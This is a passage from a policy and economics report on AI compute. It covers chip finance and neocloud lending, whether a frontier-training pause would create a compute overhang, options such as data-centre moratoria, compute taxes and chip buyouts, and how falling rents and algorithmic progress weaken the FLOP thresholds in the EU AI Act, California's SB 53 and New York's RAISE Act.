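OpenAI is a harder case, because it has signed contracts that it can't pay for out of current revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report, puts the company's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade. That would be almost $190 billion a year if spread evenly over four years. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast. The Journal's sources largely blamed the poor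 reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2.

OpenAI had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and expected to use up $45 billion of cash in 2026, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It could therefore pay its bills for some time. According to *Nvidia-Aktie* (2026), OpenAI had not announced any cuts to infrastructure spending. Its commitment to five gigawatts of Nvidia's Rubin systems was binding, according to the same article, but Nvidia's earlier plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI was a letter of intent that never became a contract. Nvidia invested $30 billion instead.

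### Nvidia's promises to its suppliers

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October, 103% more than a year earlier. Its commitments to buy supply and capacity have grown much faster, from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Of that $390 billion, $203 billion is due in the financial year that starts in early 2027.

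These commitments could keep Nvidia supplying chips after demand has weakened. If customers cancelled orders during a slowdown, Nvidia would still have to pay for much of the memory and manufacturing capacity. It would therefore have a strong reason to sell the chips anyway, by cutting prices or helping customers pay for them. At the time, however, it was planning to raise prices to cover higher component costs. If the $50,000 in the break-even example rose by 10%, the rent needed to break even at 12% interest would rise by about 20 cents.

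Nvidia also supports demand by renting computing power itself. Its commitments for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the quarter, according to Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (2026). Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion for a data-centre campus in Ohio that will serve OpenAI. If OpenAI stopped paying, Nvidia could lose a customer and owe money on OpenAI's behalf.

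Nvidia told investors that demand still exceeded supply. According to Asianet Newsable, Beth Kindig of the investment firm IO Fund agreed, pointing out that cloud companies' backlog of signed contracts had grown from $2 trillion to $2.5 trillion in three months. But the backlog is worth only as much as customers can pay, and OpenAI is one of the largest customers.

### Neoclouds and their lenders

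Neoclouds are likely to cut back first, because they depend on lenders who can change their terms within weeks. Waters (2026) cites a Bloomberg interview in which Stanley Lee said that lenders who had lent 80% of a chip's value in the summer now wanted to lend only 50% to 60%. For a $50,000 GPU, a neocloud would have to put up $20,000 to $25,000 of its own money instead of $10,000.

When lenders cover less of a chip's price, the break-even rent rises even if the interest rate stays the same, because shareholders expect a higher return than lenders. Suppose lenders charge 12% and shareholders want 25%. If the loan covers 80% of the price, the average cost of money is 14.6% and the chip needs to earn about $2.61 an hour to break even. If it covers 55%, the average cost is nearly 18% and the chip needs to earn about $2.77.

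CoreWeave owed about $46.8 billion at the end of September, more than double what it owed at the start of the year. Waters reports that in late November, insuring its debt against default cost a record of about 13% of the insured amount per year. Reuters' *AI stocks slide as investors weigh rising costs of infrastructure buildout* reports that the cost of insuring the debt of Oracle, Alphabet and SpaceX also reached record levels.

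The 18% yield on CoreWeave's bonds probably overstates what the company would pay to finance new chips. Waters reports that banks were arranging a $4.5 billion loan for CoreWeave, secured by GPUs and tied to a contract with Meta, so the lenders were relying partly on Meta's ability to pay. SpaceX borrowed against some of its chips at about 7.75%, and at that rate the break-even rent in the example would be $2.28. A neocloud with a wealthy tenant can therefore keep building at rents that would lose money for a neocloud without one.

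Other funding was also becoming harder to get. Nvidia had cut its support agreements with neoclouds from $36 billion to $32 billion, and they now take effect only if the neocloud finds financing and gets the capacity running. By mid-November, large investment firms had paid out none of the about $500 billion in data-centre loans they had promised in August, according to Newcomer, a newsletter about start-ups.

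Most of this pressure had causes other than training pauses. Investors had been worrying about neocloud debt since October, Reuters reports, and the Democrats' victory in the November midterms added to their fears by making tougher AI regulation and more obstacles to construction seem more likely. Lenders can react to the prospect of a legally required slowdown before the law is written. If they do, neoclouds will build less and companies with plenty of cash will own more of the new chips.

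### Google and Gemini 4 Neon

Google released a well-received model, Gemini 4 Neon, in November, while Anthropic was holding back the pretraining of its next model. Google was probably not taking advantage of the pause, because it would have needed months to train and test Neon, and investors had learned of Anthropic's delay only in late October. Newcomer says Neon "had long been in the works".

Google had its own reasons to hurry. Gemini 3.5 Pro had run late, and some analysts had declared Google out of the race. The Business Times reports that Google announced another model, Gemini 4 Carbon, just before its results on 28 October to counter the view that it had fallen behind.

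Neon took market share after its release, according to Forlini. Anthropic's delay doesn't explain the gain, because its existing models stayed on sale. The model it postponed had not started pretraining, so customers could not have bought it in November even on the original schedule.

If Google brought forward a large training run or ordered extra chips after learning of the delay, that would be better evidence of a response. Google has mixed incentives. It would gain from overtaking Anthropic, but it owns part of Anthropic, which is also a major customer, so it would lose if Anthropic became too weak to pay.

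### The fibre-optic glut

In the late 1990s, telecommunications companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable across the United States and under the oceans. Many of their plans relied on a popular claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, but it was doubling only about once a year. Engineers were also learning to send much more data through each strand. By 2001 there was far more capacity than customers wanted, and prices collapsed.

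Shareholders and lenders took most of the losses. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, went bankrupt in January 2002. WorldCom followed in July after an accounting fraud came to light. Equipment makers such as Lucent and Nortel had lent customers money to buy their products, then lost both the loans and the orders. Newcomer sees a similar danger in chip companies that invest in their own customers.

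The cables stayed in the ground when their owners went bankrupt. New owners bought the networks for a small fraction of what they had cost to build, so they could charge low prices without losing money. Internet companies, including Google, later bought unused fibre cheaply, and video streaming eventually filled much of the capacity. The firms that gained most had often not paid for the construction.

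If a slowdown bankrupted heavily indebted neoclouds, their chips could likewise pass to stronger companies at low prices. But fibre can sit unused for ten years until demand catches up, whereas a GPU loses most of its value in five or six, so the new owners would have to find uses for the chips quickly. Buildings and power connections last longer. Alphabet says that about 35% of its spending on technical infrastructure goes to data centres, which have useful lives of seven to 40 years, and the rest goes to servers and networking equipment. In an AI glut, perhaps a third of the investment would keep its value long enough to benefit later builders.

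### Unilateral, coordinated and legally binding slowdowns

When one firm slows down alone, compute rental prices barely move and its rivals have a chance to gain ground. Its suppliers will usually keep building, because the firm must still pay them under its take-or-pay contracts. A delay of a few weeks should therefore have almost no effect on construction. If the firm held back for a year or more, a competitor that had been far behind might well build more.

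A coordinated slowdown lowers rents further and leaves fewer outsiders to take advantage of them. Its weakness is that the members distrust each other. If the agreement limits training but not chip purchases, each member has a reason to keep buying chips so that it can restart quickly if another breaks the deal. The members could agree to limit purchases too, but competition authorities might object to such an agreement between rivals.

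A law also binds firms that would rather race, and it is harder to abandon than a voluntary promise. A long legal slowdown is therefore the most likely of the three to reduce building, first at neoclouds and later at hyperscalers. Building could increase before the law takes effect, if firms hurry to order chips or start training runs while they still can. Foreign firms outside the law would still have a reason to build. A limit on training would not ban renting chips, so most take-or-pay contracts would probably remain in force and keep paying for construction already under way.

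A moratorium on data centres stops construction, but by raising rents it could make building profitable in places outside the moratorium that were too expensive before.

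## Would a pause store up a jump in capability?

If companies keep installing chips while developers pause frontier training, those developers could start much larger runs as soon as the pause ends. This unused capacity is called a compute overhang. At current growth rates, models would probably return only part of the way to the level they would have reached without the pause, rather than make the one dangerous leap that critics of a pause fear would replace gradual progress. For models to leap beyond that level, developers would have to give training a much larger share of their chips than they do now.

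### The overhang argument

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, used the idea to argue for an earlier arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most kinds of work. Fewer chips would then exist for the first AGI to use, and he thought the later rise to far more powerful systems would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang". Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* objects that Altman has since tried to expand the supply of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's own computing power grew roughly 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, without any pause.

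Nora Belrose used this idea to argue against a pause in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), part of a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. She expected alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, to stall during a pause because nobody could test new theories against new models. She also thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from sudden improvements, which leave people little chance to find and correct problems. On this view, a pause that made progress more sudden would do harm even if it gave researchers more time.

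The argument depends on four claims:

1. Chips keep accumulating during the pause.
2. The pause ends abruptly.
3. Developers can use the accumulated chips for training straight away.
4. Larger training runs bring a sudden gain in capability.

In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Zach Stein-Perlman contrasts two simple models of what happens after a pause. In one, progress follows an underlying curve, and developers return to it as soon as the pause ends. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate from where it stopped, so a one-year pause leaves capabilities a year behind permanently. He thinks the truth is somewhere between them but does not know where.

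### Do chips keep accumulating?

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales grow at a steady rate for long enough, the total stock of computing power grows at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* separately estimates growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. Growth has slowed a little since 2025, when the stock roughly tripled.

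Training runs have grown faster than the stock. The compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020 (Epoch AI's likely range is fourfold to sixfold), because developers have used more and better chips and trained for longer. Epoch AI finds that training times have grown 1.4-fold a year and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027, the length at which extending a run further would no longer make economic sense. If training times stopped growing, fivefold growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. The trend is also less certain than it looks, because developers of closed models have published little about their training compute since early 2025.

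The strongest reply to the claim that chips will pile up is that a pause may reduce investment in them. *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took a recent chip shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause. If chipmakers plan cautiously even when demand is booming, they are unlikely to keep expanding as fast after their largest customers stop training. A commenter argued the opposite, imagining three new generations of Nvidia chips during a three-year pause. If each generation were four times better, a developer could buy 64 times as much compute for the same money. The developer could buy only 3.3 times as much if performance per dollar improved by 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

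Lower investment would still add a lot of chips. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of it arrived in the past year. The table uses that share and the 49% improvement to estimate the stock after another year, ignoring the few chips that owners retire.

| Spending on chips during the year | Stock at the end (start = 100) |
|---|---|
| Enough to keep up 2.5-fold growth | 250 |
| Same as the year before | 189 |
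| Half the year before | 145 |
| None | 100 |

Even if spending halved, AI developers and the companies they rent computing power from would have 45% more of it after a year. Spending is unlikely to fall that fast, because a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build and the sites due to open next year are already well under way. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest known site, has about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

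### One year and six weeks

Suppose that the largest run developers can carry out, given their chips, money and engineering, grows g-fold a year during a pause. If growth returns to its old fivefold rate afterwards, the lasting delay is

lasting delay = length of pause × (1 − ln g ÷ ln 5)

Run sizes in the table are relative to the last run before the pause, which has size 1. Without a pause, run size would have reached about 1.20 after six weeks and 5 after a year.

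| Yearly growth in feasible run size | First run after one year | Lasting delay | First run after six weeks | Lasting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold | 5 | None | 1.20 | None |
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 | 5.2 months | 1.11 | 2.6 weeks |
| Twofold | 2 | 6.8 months | 1.08 | 3.4 weeks |
| None | 1 | 12 months | 1.00 | 6 weeks |

If feasible run size keeps growing fivefold during the pause, the first run afterward can return to the old trend, and the pause has no lasting effect on training scale. If feasible run size grows only as fast as the chip stock, or more slowly because investment has weakened, part of the delay is permanent. If spending stayed flat, the chip stock would grow about twofold.

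In the fivefold case, the first model after the pause is no more capable than the one developers would have had on that date without a pause, but it is a larger step up from the previous model. A developer that usually starts a new run every six months makes each one about 2.2 times larger than the last. After a one-year pause, its next run could be five times larger than the last. A six-week delay would raise the usual 2.2-fold step to about 2.7-fold, which would hardly create a new kind of risk.

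A full return to trend after a one-year pause would also deliver about a year's progress at once. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has been rising by about 14 points a year. Larger training runs produced only part of that gain, so a developer would also need a year's improvement in algorithms to make up all 14 points.

To get ahead of the trend, a developer would have to increase its run size more than fivefold during the year. If it had 2.5 times as many chips and raised the share used for the run from a quarter to a half, it would only get back to the trend. If it used all its chips, the run would be ten times as large as the last one and about five months ahead of the trend, but the developer would have no chips left to serve its customers.

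### Could developers use the chips at once?

When a pause ends, customers may already be using the chips that accumulated during it. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips still exceeds supply. A developer that moved training chips to inference during the pause would give up a lot of revenue by moving them back, and might break contracts with customers. It might do so anyway if it thought a rival was about to take the lead, so using the chips for inference reduces the overhang but doesn't remove it.

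The chips are also spread across many sites and owners. At the end of 2025, the largest data centre on Epoch AI's list had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, or a little over 2% of all those sold. Developers can split a training run between sites, but must then send large amounts of data over slower connections.

Some capacity is unused even without a pause. If Colossus 2 ran for 90 days at 40% of its peak speed, counting each H100-equivalent as 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, it would perform about 4.7 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP. That is about nine times the compute used for Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had an estimate earlier in 2026. Newer undisclosed runs may well be larger than Grok 4's, but the gap suggests that the number of chips is not the only limit on run size.

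A developer's lack of experience with larger runs would also limit the jump. Stein-Perlman argues that a run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP would go better if the developer had completed one of 10<sup>27</sup> a year earlier. Faults that rarely matter on 10,000 chips can stop a run on a million, and a developer may need more data and more practice tasks to make good use of a larger run. It would also need time to test the finished model. After a long pause, a developer would therefore have good reason to try an intermediate size first, though it might skip that step because of competition.

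A pause would also weaken the feedback that speeds up AI development. New models bring in revenue, attract researchers and help write the code for their successors. Stein-Perlman concludes that this makes it less realistic for capabilities to catch up fully after a pause. The effect would be small if the rules stopped only the largest training runs, because developers could keep selling existing models, running experiments and improving their algorithms.

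There is little historical evidence for overhangs. In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies?*, Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that stopped advancing and then leapt back to their old trend, and found none. He later commented that data on warship tonnage seemed to show an overhang for the US navy between the world wars, when treaties restricted naval building, and perhaps for the Italian navy. The other great powers showed nothing similar. A reader of AI Impacts objected that most technologies depend on research into them, whereas AI may depend mainly on compute, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause. That is a fair reason not to rely heavily on the historical cases.

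An overhang can make a pause less useful without making it harmful. Even if capabilities later catch up completely, a one-year pause keeps more capable models out of use for a year, and researchers can study existing models in the meantime. Belrose doubts they would learn much. Stein-Perlman thinks time is more valuable later, when researchers can work with models closer to the dangerous ones. On his view, the worst outcome would be an early pause followed by rapid progress through the most dangerous levels of capability.

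### Restarting in stages

The size of the jump depends on how the pause ends. A legal ceiling on training compute could expire on a fixed date or end when developers meet a condition, or a court could strike it down or a new government repeal it. Stein-Perlman suggests a ceiling that rises gradually, or safety audits of training runs in place of a temporary ceiling.

For example, regulators could allow runs twice the old size when the pause ends and double the limit every three months. A developer would have to wait six months to start a run more than four times the size of its last one, and everyone could examine smaller new models first. Three months may be too short for that, since large runs can take months.

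A staged restart would also spread the rise in chip rents over several months. If a halt had cut demand by 20% and rents by 31%, letting all developers back at once could raise rents by 45% in a few weeks. Developers would bear most of the cost of a staged restart, because they would keep paying for chips they could not yet use as planned.

The limits would be hard to keep in place. Developers with idle chips and impatient investors would press for each increase to come early, and the limits would become harder to monitor as the world's total compute grew.

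### Limiting chip production

A limit on chip production would reduce the overhang by slowing growth in the stock of computing power. If governments held the total computing power of new chips to the previous year's level, the stock would grow 1.6-fold in a year instead of 2.5-fold. With the same share of chips and the same training time, a one-year pause would then leave a lasting delay of about eight and a half months, instead of just over five.

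With the production limit, rents would rise sharply if other demand kept growing. Suppose a training halt removes 20% of demand, while all other demand triples over the year. With a demand elasticity of 0.5 and a supply elasticity of 0.1, rents would end the year about 7% lower without the limit and almost twice as high with it. Under the limit, everyone renting chips would pay more, and companies that already owned chips would profit.

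A limit on the number of chips would also miss improvements in each chip. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the stock of computing power would grow 2.25-fold a year, with more efficient chips contributing a factor of 1.35. Shipments of Google's TPUs through Broadcom rose by 65% in the third quarter of 2026, to about 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. Regulators would have to set the limit in computing power and update it with every new design.

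The biggest obstacle is international coordination. Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and the United States would have to agree on the limit, and China would gain ground on everyone else unless it restrained its own chipmakers.

### Data-centre moratoria

In the United States, the most active proposals would limit data centres instead of chips. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. It would halt new data centres until comprehensive regulations are in place, according to Food & Water Watch's *Congress*, a campaign page supporting the bill. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) reports that leading and incoming House Democrats joined the call in November.

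The bill would be hard to pass. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, according to American Journal News' *Dems take first steps to curb data center expansion* (2026). They would need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and two thirds of both houses to override a veto by President Trump, who has praised data centres. A narrower bill would ban data centres on public land. The Nation's *2028 Democratic Hopefuls Take on Data Centers* describes a competing resolution from Representative Ro Khanna.

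States and towns have moved faster. Hundreds of municipalities have banned data-centre development, and UA.News' *Senator Sanders calls on US to impose moratorium on data centers* reports that the incoming governor of Texas, Gina Hinojosa, plans to halt new projects until the state adopts safeguards. Reports differ on whether New York has acted. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion article by campaigners, says that Governor Kathy Hochul announced a one-year moratorium, but American Journal News wrote in November that lawmakers were still considering a statewide ban.

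A moratorium on new data center projects would do little to reduce the overhang from a one-year pause, because owners could still finish and upgrade existing sites. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, expected local measures not to affect most existing projects. The stock of compute would take about two years to fall clearly below where it would have been otherwise. Rents would then rise, although owners might ask for more on long contracts as soon as the law passed.

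The main weakness of an American construction moratorium as AI policy is that developers can build elsewhere. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, so the moratorium would cover most current construction. But a planned OpenAI site in the United Arab Emirates is due to grow from about 250,000 H100-equivalents in December 2026 to two million by January 2028. The moratorium's supporters also mostly want to keep electricity bills down and protect water supplies and neighbourhoods, so they may accept a law that does little to slow frontier training.

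### Taxing compute

A tax on GPU-hours would make companies order fewer chips without banning any training run. Stein-Perlman says the overhang argument clearly doesn't apply to policies that raise the cost of compute. This is mostly right. Repealing the tax would immediately make training cheaper, but companies would have fewer chips than if the tax had never existed.

In the short run, owners would pay most of the tax because they can't easily withdraw their chips. Suppose a government taxes a GPU that rents for $2 an hour at 50 cents an hour. With the elasticities used for the production limit, customers would pay about $2.09, owners would keep $1.59, and use would fall by only about 2%. Over several years, owners would stop buying chips unless customers covered the tax. The break-even rent of $2.48 calculated earlier for a new chip would rise to $2.98, and the stock of chips would grow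 more slowly.

A worldwide tax of 50 cents per hour of use on each of the 16 million H100-equivalents operating at the end of 2025 would raise about $56 billion a year at 80% utilisation. The tax would fall on useful inference as well as risky training. A government could tax only training, but it would then have to know what each chip was being used for.

No tax guarantees a limit, because a developer racing for the lead might pay several times the normal rent on compute for a decisive training run. A tax is therefore better at slowing the growth of the compute stock than at stopping a particular run.

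### Buying surplus chips

Governments could also buy chips that developers no longer need, then lock them away or lend them to safety researchers on the condition that nobody uses them for frontier training. One million GPUs at the all-in price of $50,000 used earlier would cost $50 billion, or $10 billion a year over a five-year life, before electricity and interest.

Assuming the same elasticities, removing one million of the 16 million chips from the market would raise rents by about 11%. Neoclouds and their lenders would welcome this during a slump. But higher rents would encourage companies to buy more chips, and owners who expected the government to rescue them would take more risks. A seller that kept its building and power connection could use the public money to install newer chips within months.

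### Fishing fleets and catch limits

Fisheries have dealt with a similar problem for decades. When governments limited the total catch but let the fleet grow, too many boats competed for the same fish. In Alaska's halibut fishery, the season in the main areas had shrunk to two or three days a year by the early 1990s, because the fleet could catch the whole limit in that time. Boat owners with loans to repay also lobbied against lower limits. In Europe, ministers regularly set limits above the levels scientists recommended.

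A fleet of idle chips could put the same pressure on a training pause. Owners would lose money each month and argue that the danger had passed. The overhang would then make the pause more likely to end early, and the first runs afterwards larger.

Governments have often tried to buy the extra fishing boats. In the late 1990s, the United States spent nearly $25 million to remove 79 boats from New England's cod and haddock fisheries. In 2000, the General Accounting Office, Congress's audit agency, found that dozens of previously inactive boats had since started fishing, replacing much of the lost capacity. A 2003 buyout on the Pacific coast removed 91 trawlers and cancelled their permits, so new boats could not simply take their places. The remaining fishers agreed to repay most of the $46 million cost through a fee on their catch. A chip buyout would need an equivalent of the cancelled permit,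 such as a limit on replacing the chips in the data centre.

After Canada restricted salmon licences in British Columbia in 1969, owners replaced small boats with larger, better-equipped ones, and the fleet's fishing power grew even as the number of boats fell. A limit on the number of chips could similarly lead chipmakers to make each chip more powerful.

Alaska's halibut fishery ended its race for fish in 1995 by giving each boat owner a share of the total catch, which they could sell or use at any time in a much longer season. A government could similarly give each developer a tradable share of permitted training compute. Developers would then gain less from hoarding chips for the end of a pause, though regulators would have to measure training compute as reliably as fishery regulators measure catches.

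Surplus chips should create less lasting pressure than surplus boats, because a halibut boat has few uses outside fishing and can last for decades.

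## Do limits on training compute weaken when compute gets cheaper?

A compute threshold is set in operations, not dollars, so a fall in GPU rental prices does not change which training runs it covers. Lower prices let more firms afford runs above the threshold, which makes a ban on such runs harder to enforce. Better algorithms weaken a threshold more, because they reduce the number of operations needed to reach a given capability. A new model can then be trained below the threshold and still have capabilities that previously required a run above it.

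### The thresholds now in law

To apply a threshold, a developer adds up the operations it uses to train a model. The developer chooses the number of chips and the running time in advance, so it knows before training starts whether the run will exceed the threshold. It can't test what the model can do until at least part of the training is finished.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duties | Applies from |
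|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Any company offering such a model in the EU | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | January 2027 |

In the EU, a general-purpose model that crosses the threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to persuade the Commission that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in the same category, and can change the threshold without a new law.

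California requires developers to publish a report when they release a frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. Larger developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. New York's act, as amended before taking effect, closely follows California's law.

These are duties to test, report and take precautions, and none of the three laws forbids a training run because of its size. The Commission can order a company to withdraw a dangerous model from the European market, but that power depends on the model's risk, not its FLOP count.

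Outright bans exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. The number of groups that can afford to exceed the limit matters much more for a ban than for a reporting rule. A regulator can still demand a missing report afterwards, but by the time a developer has broken a ban, the model already exists and someone may have copied it.

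### The cost of a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP run

An H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in the number format commonly used for training. At 40% of that speed, the GPU-hours needed are

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 3,600) ≈ 70 million

About 32,500 H100s could complete this run in 90 days, which is less than 2% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. The table shows the run's cost at three rents. The highest, $3.19 an hour, is between the transaction and advertised rents of October 2026. The 31% fall is the one calculated earlier for a 20% loss of demand.

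| Rent per H100-hour | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3.19 | $2.2 million | $22 million | $224 million |
| $2.20 (31% lower) | $1.5 million | $15 million | $155 million |
| $1.60 (half) | $1.1 million | $11 million | $112 million |

The figures in the table leave out staff, data, experiments and failed attempts. Final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. A firm copying known methods would need fewer experiments, so its total bill would be closer to the table's figures.

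If the rental price of compute halves, a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs half as much but still uses the same number of operations. More firms can then afford to cross a reporting threshold, and those that do take on the same duties as the firms already above it. Some of them will be well behind the frontier, but the revenue tests in California and New York spare the smaller ones the heaviest duties.

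A threshold stated in dollars can stop covering some models when GPU rents fall. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered a new model only if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost more than $100 million at market prices. With the assumptions used here, a run of exactly 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP costs less than $100 million once H100s rent for under $1.42 an hour, 16% below the one-year contract rent of October 2025. If the bill had become law, a slump in the GPU market could have exempted some models without any change in how developers trained them.

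A spending test has a milder version of this problem. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's June 2026 framework for federal regulation, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Suppose a developer with little revenue spends $1.1 billion a year on AI research, half of it on compute. If compute rents fell by 31% and the developer bought no extra compute, its spending would drop to $930 million and the rules would no longer apply to it.

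### How fast algorithms improve

Algorithmic progress means getting the same performance from less training compute. Developers achieve it with better model designs, better data and more efficient training methods. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it halves in about seven and a half months:

12 × ln 2 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 7.6 months

For a firm trying to reach a fixed capability, halving the rent therefore helps as much as seven to eight months of algorithmic progress. The 31% fall in the table is equivalent to about four months. The 1.8% fall that OpenAI's first pause might have caused, at the upper end of the earlier estimate, is equivalent to about six days.

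A rough central estimate is that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold a year. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold in seven years, or 1.7-fold a year. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of five to 14 months. In a January 2025 essay on export controls, Anthropic's Dario Amodei guessed that the rate had reached about fourfold a year.

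| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Progress worth a halving of rent | Time until 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP performance needs only 10<sup>25</sup> |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 1.7-fold | 16 months | 4.4 years |
| Language models, slow end | 1.8-fold | 14 months | 3.9 years |
| Language models, central | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Amodei's guess | 4-fold | 6 months | 1.7 years |
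| Language models, fast end | 5.3-fold | 5 months | 1.4 years |

These estimates predate the models of 2026, and the current rate may be higher. It may also differ between developers. Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that much of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs far more than small ones, and that small models had improved much more slowly than the headline rate. If that still holds, a developer working well below a threshold will not get the full threefold gain each year.

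Unlike a drop in chip rental prices, algorithmic progress doesn't reverse when demand recovers. A slowdown could reduce this progress, since researchers need compute to test new ideas, but only if the slowdown covers experiments. A pause limited to large training runs would free chips for experiments and might well speed up the discovery of more efficient methods.

### Wider access and better performance

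Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of cheaper hardware and better algorithms, both of which provide more training per dollar. More firms can afford to train a model of a given capability (the access effect), and every firm can train a better model on the same budget (the performance effect).

Suppose a leading developer can spend $1 billion on a training run and a smaller one can spend $100 million. At $3.19 an hour, these budgets buy about 4.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> and 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. If rents halve, both amounts double. The smaller firm gains abilities only the leader had before, and the leader moves further ahead. The paper concludes that the developers who spend the most on compute will usually discover dangerous capabilities first. Governments then have some time to prepare before smaller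 developers can reproduce them.

A training slowdown can shorten that warning time. Leaders that have agreed not to train larger models can't use cheaper compute to move ahead, but smaller firms outside the agreement can use it to catch up. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip performance per dollar rises 49% a year, a firm with a tenth of the leaders' effective compute would match them in about 18 months on a constant budget, assuming the leaders' effective compute stays fixed. A lasting 31% fall in compute rents would shorten this to about 15 months. The smaller firm would need access to the latest methods, which is more likely if the leaders publish them or if the leaders' staff change jobs.

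### What a FLOP count misses

The current laws cover reinforcement learning. California's definition includes it by name, and the EU counts all compute intended to improve a model before release, including compute used to generate synthetic data. But a small amount of well-chosen reinforcement learning can add much more capability than the same number of operations used for pretraining.

For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek used about 147,000 GPU-hours to build its reasoning model R1 from an existing base model, about 5% of the GPU-hours needed to train the base model (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*). R1 scored about 80% on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 39% for DeepSeek's ordinary model built on the same base. The total compute for R1 was roughly a third of the EU threshold.

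Training on another model's outputs, known as distillation, costs even less. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, mostly generated by R1, to improve smaller models, including one with 32 billion weights. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token. If each example was 10,000 tokens long and was used twice, the extra training for the 32-billion-weight model would have taken about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, or around $7,000 of H100 time at $3.19 an hour. The resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-mini, then a fairly recent reasoning model, on several tests. A student model's own FLOP count is a very poor guide to what it learned from a teacher that cost far more to train.

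To address this, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature first passed covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million. The distillation compute for DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model cost about 1/700 of that amount, so the act would not have covered the model.

A training threshold also doesn't count compute used after training, when a model can write out a longer chain of reasoning, or try a problem many times and keep the best answer. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, found that developers could often get the same performance with about a tenth of the training compute by using ten to 100 times as much compute on each answer. Here a fall in rents does weaken the threshold, because it makes this substitute cheaper. If matching a larger model raised the cost of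 an answer from 10 cents to $3, halving rents would cut that to $1.50. That is still too expensive for a mass-market chatbot, but trivial for someone with a few hundred important problems, such as a criminal group looking for software flaws.

### Hooker's critique and the defence of thresholds

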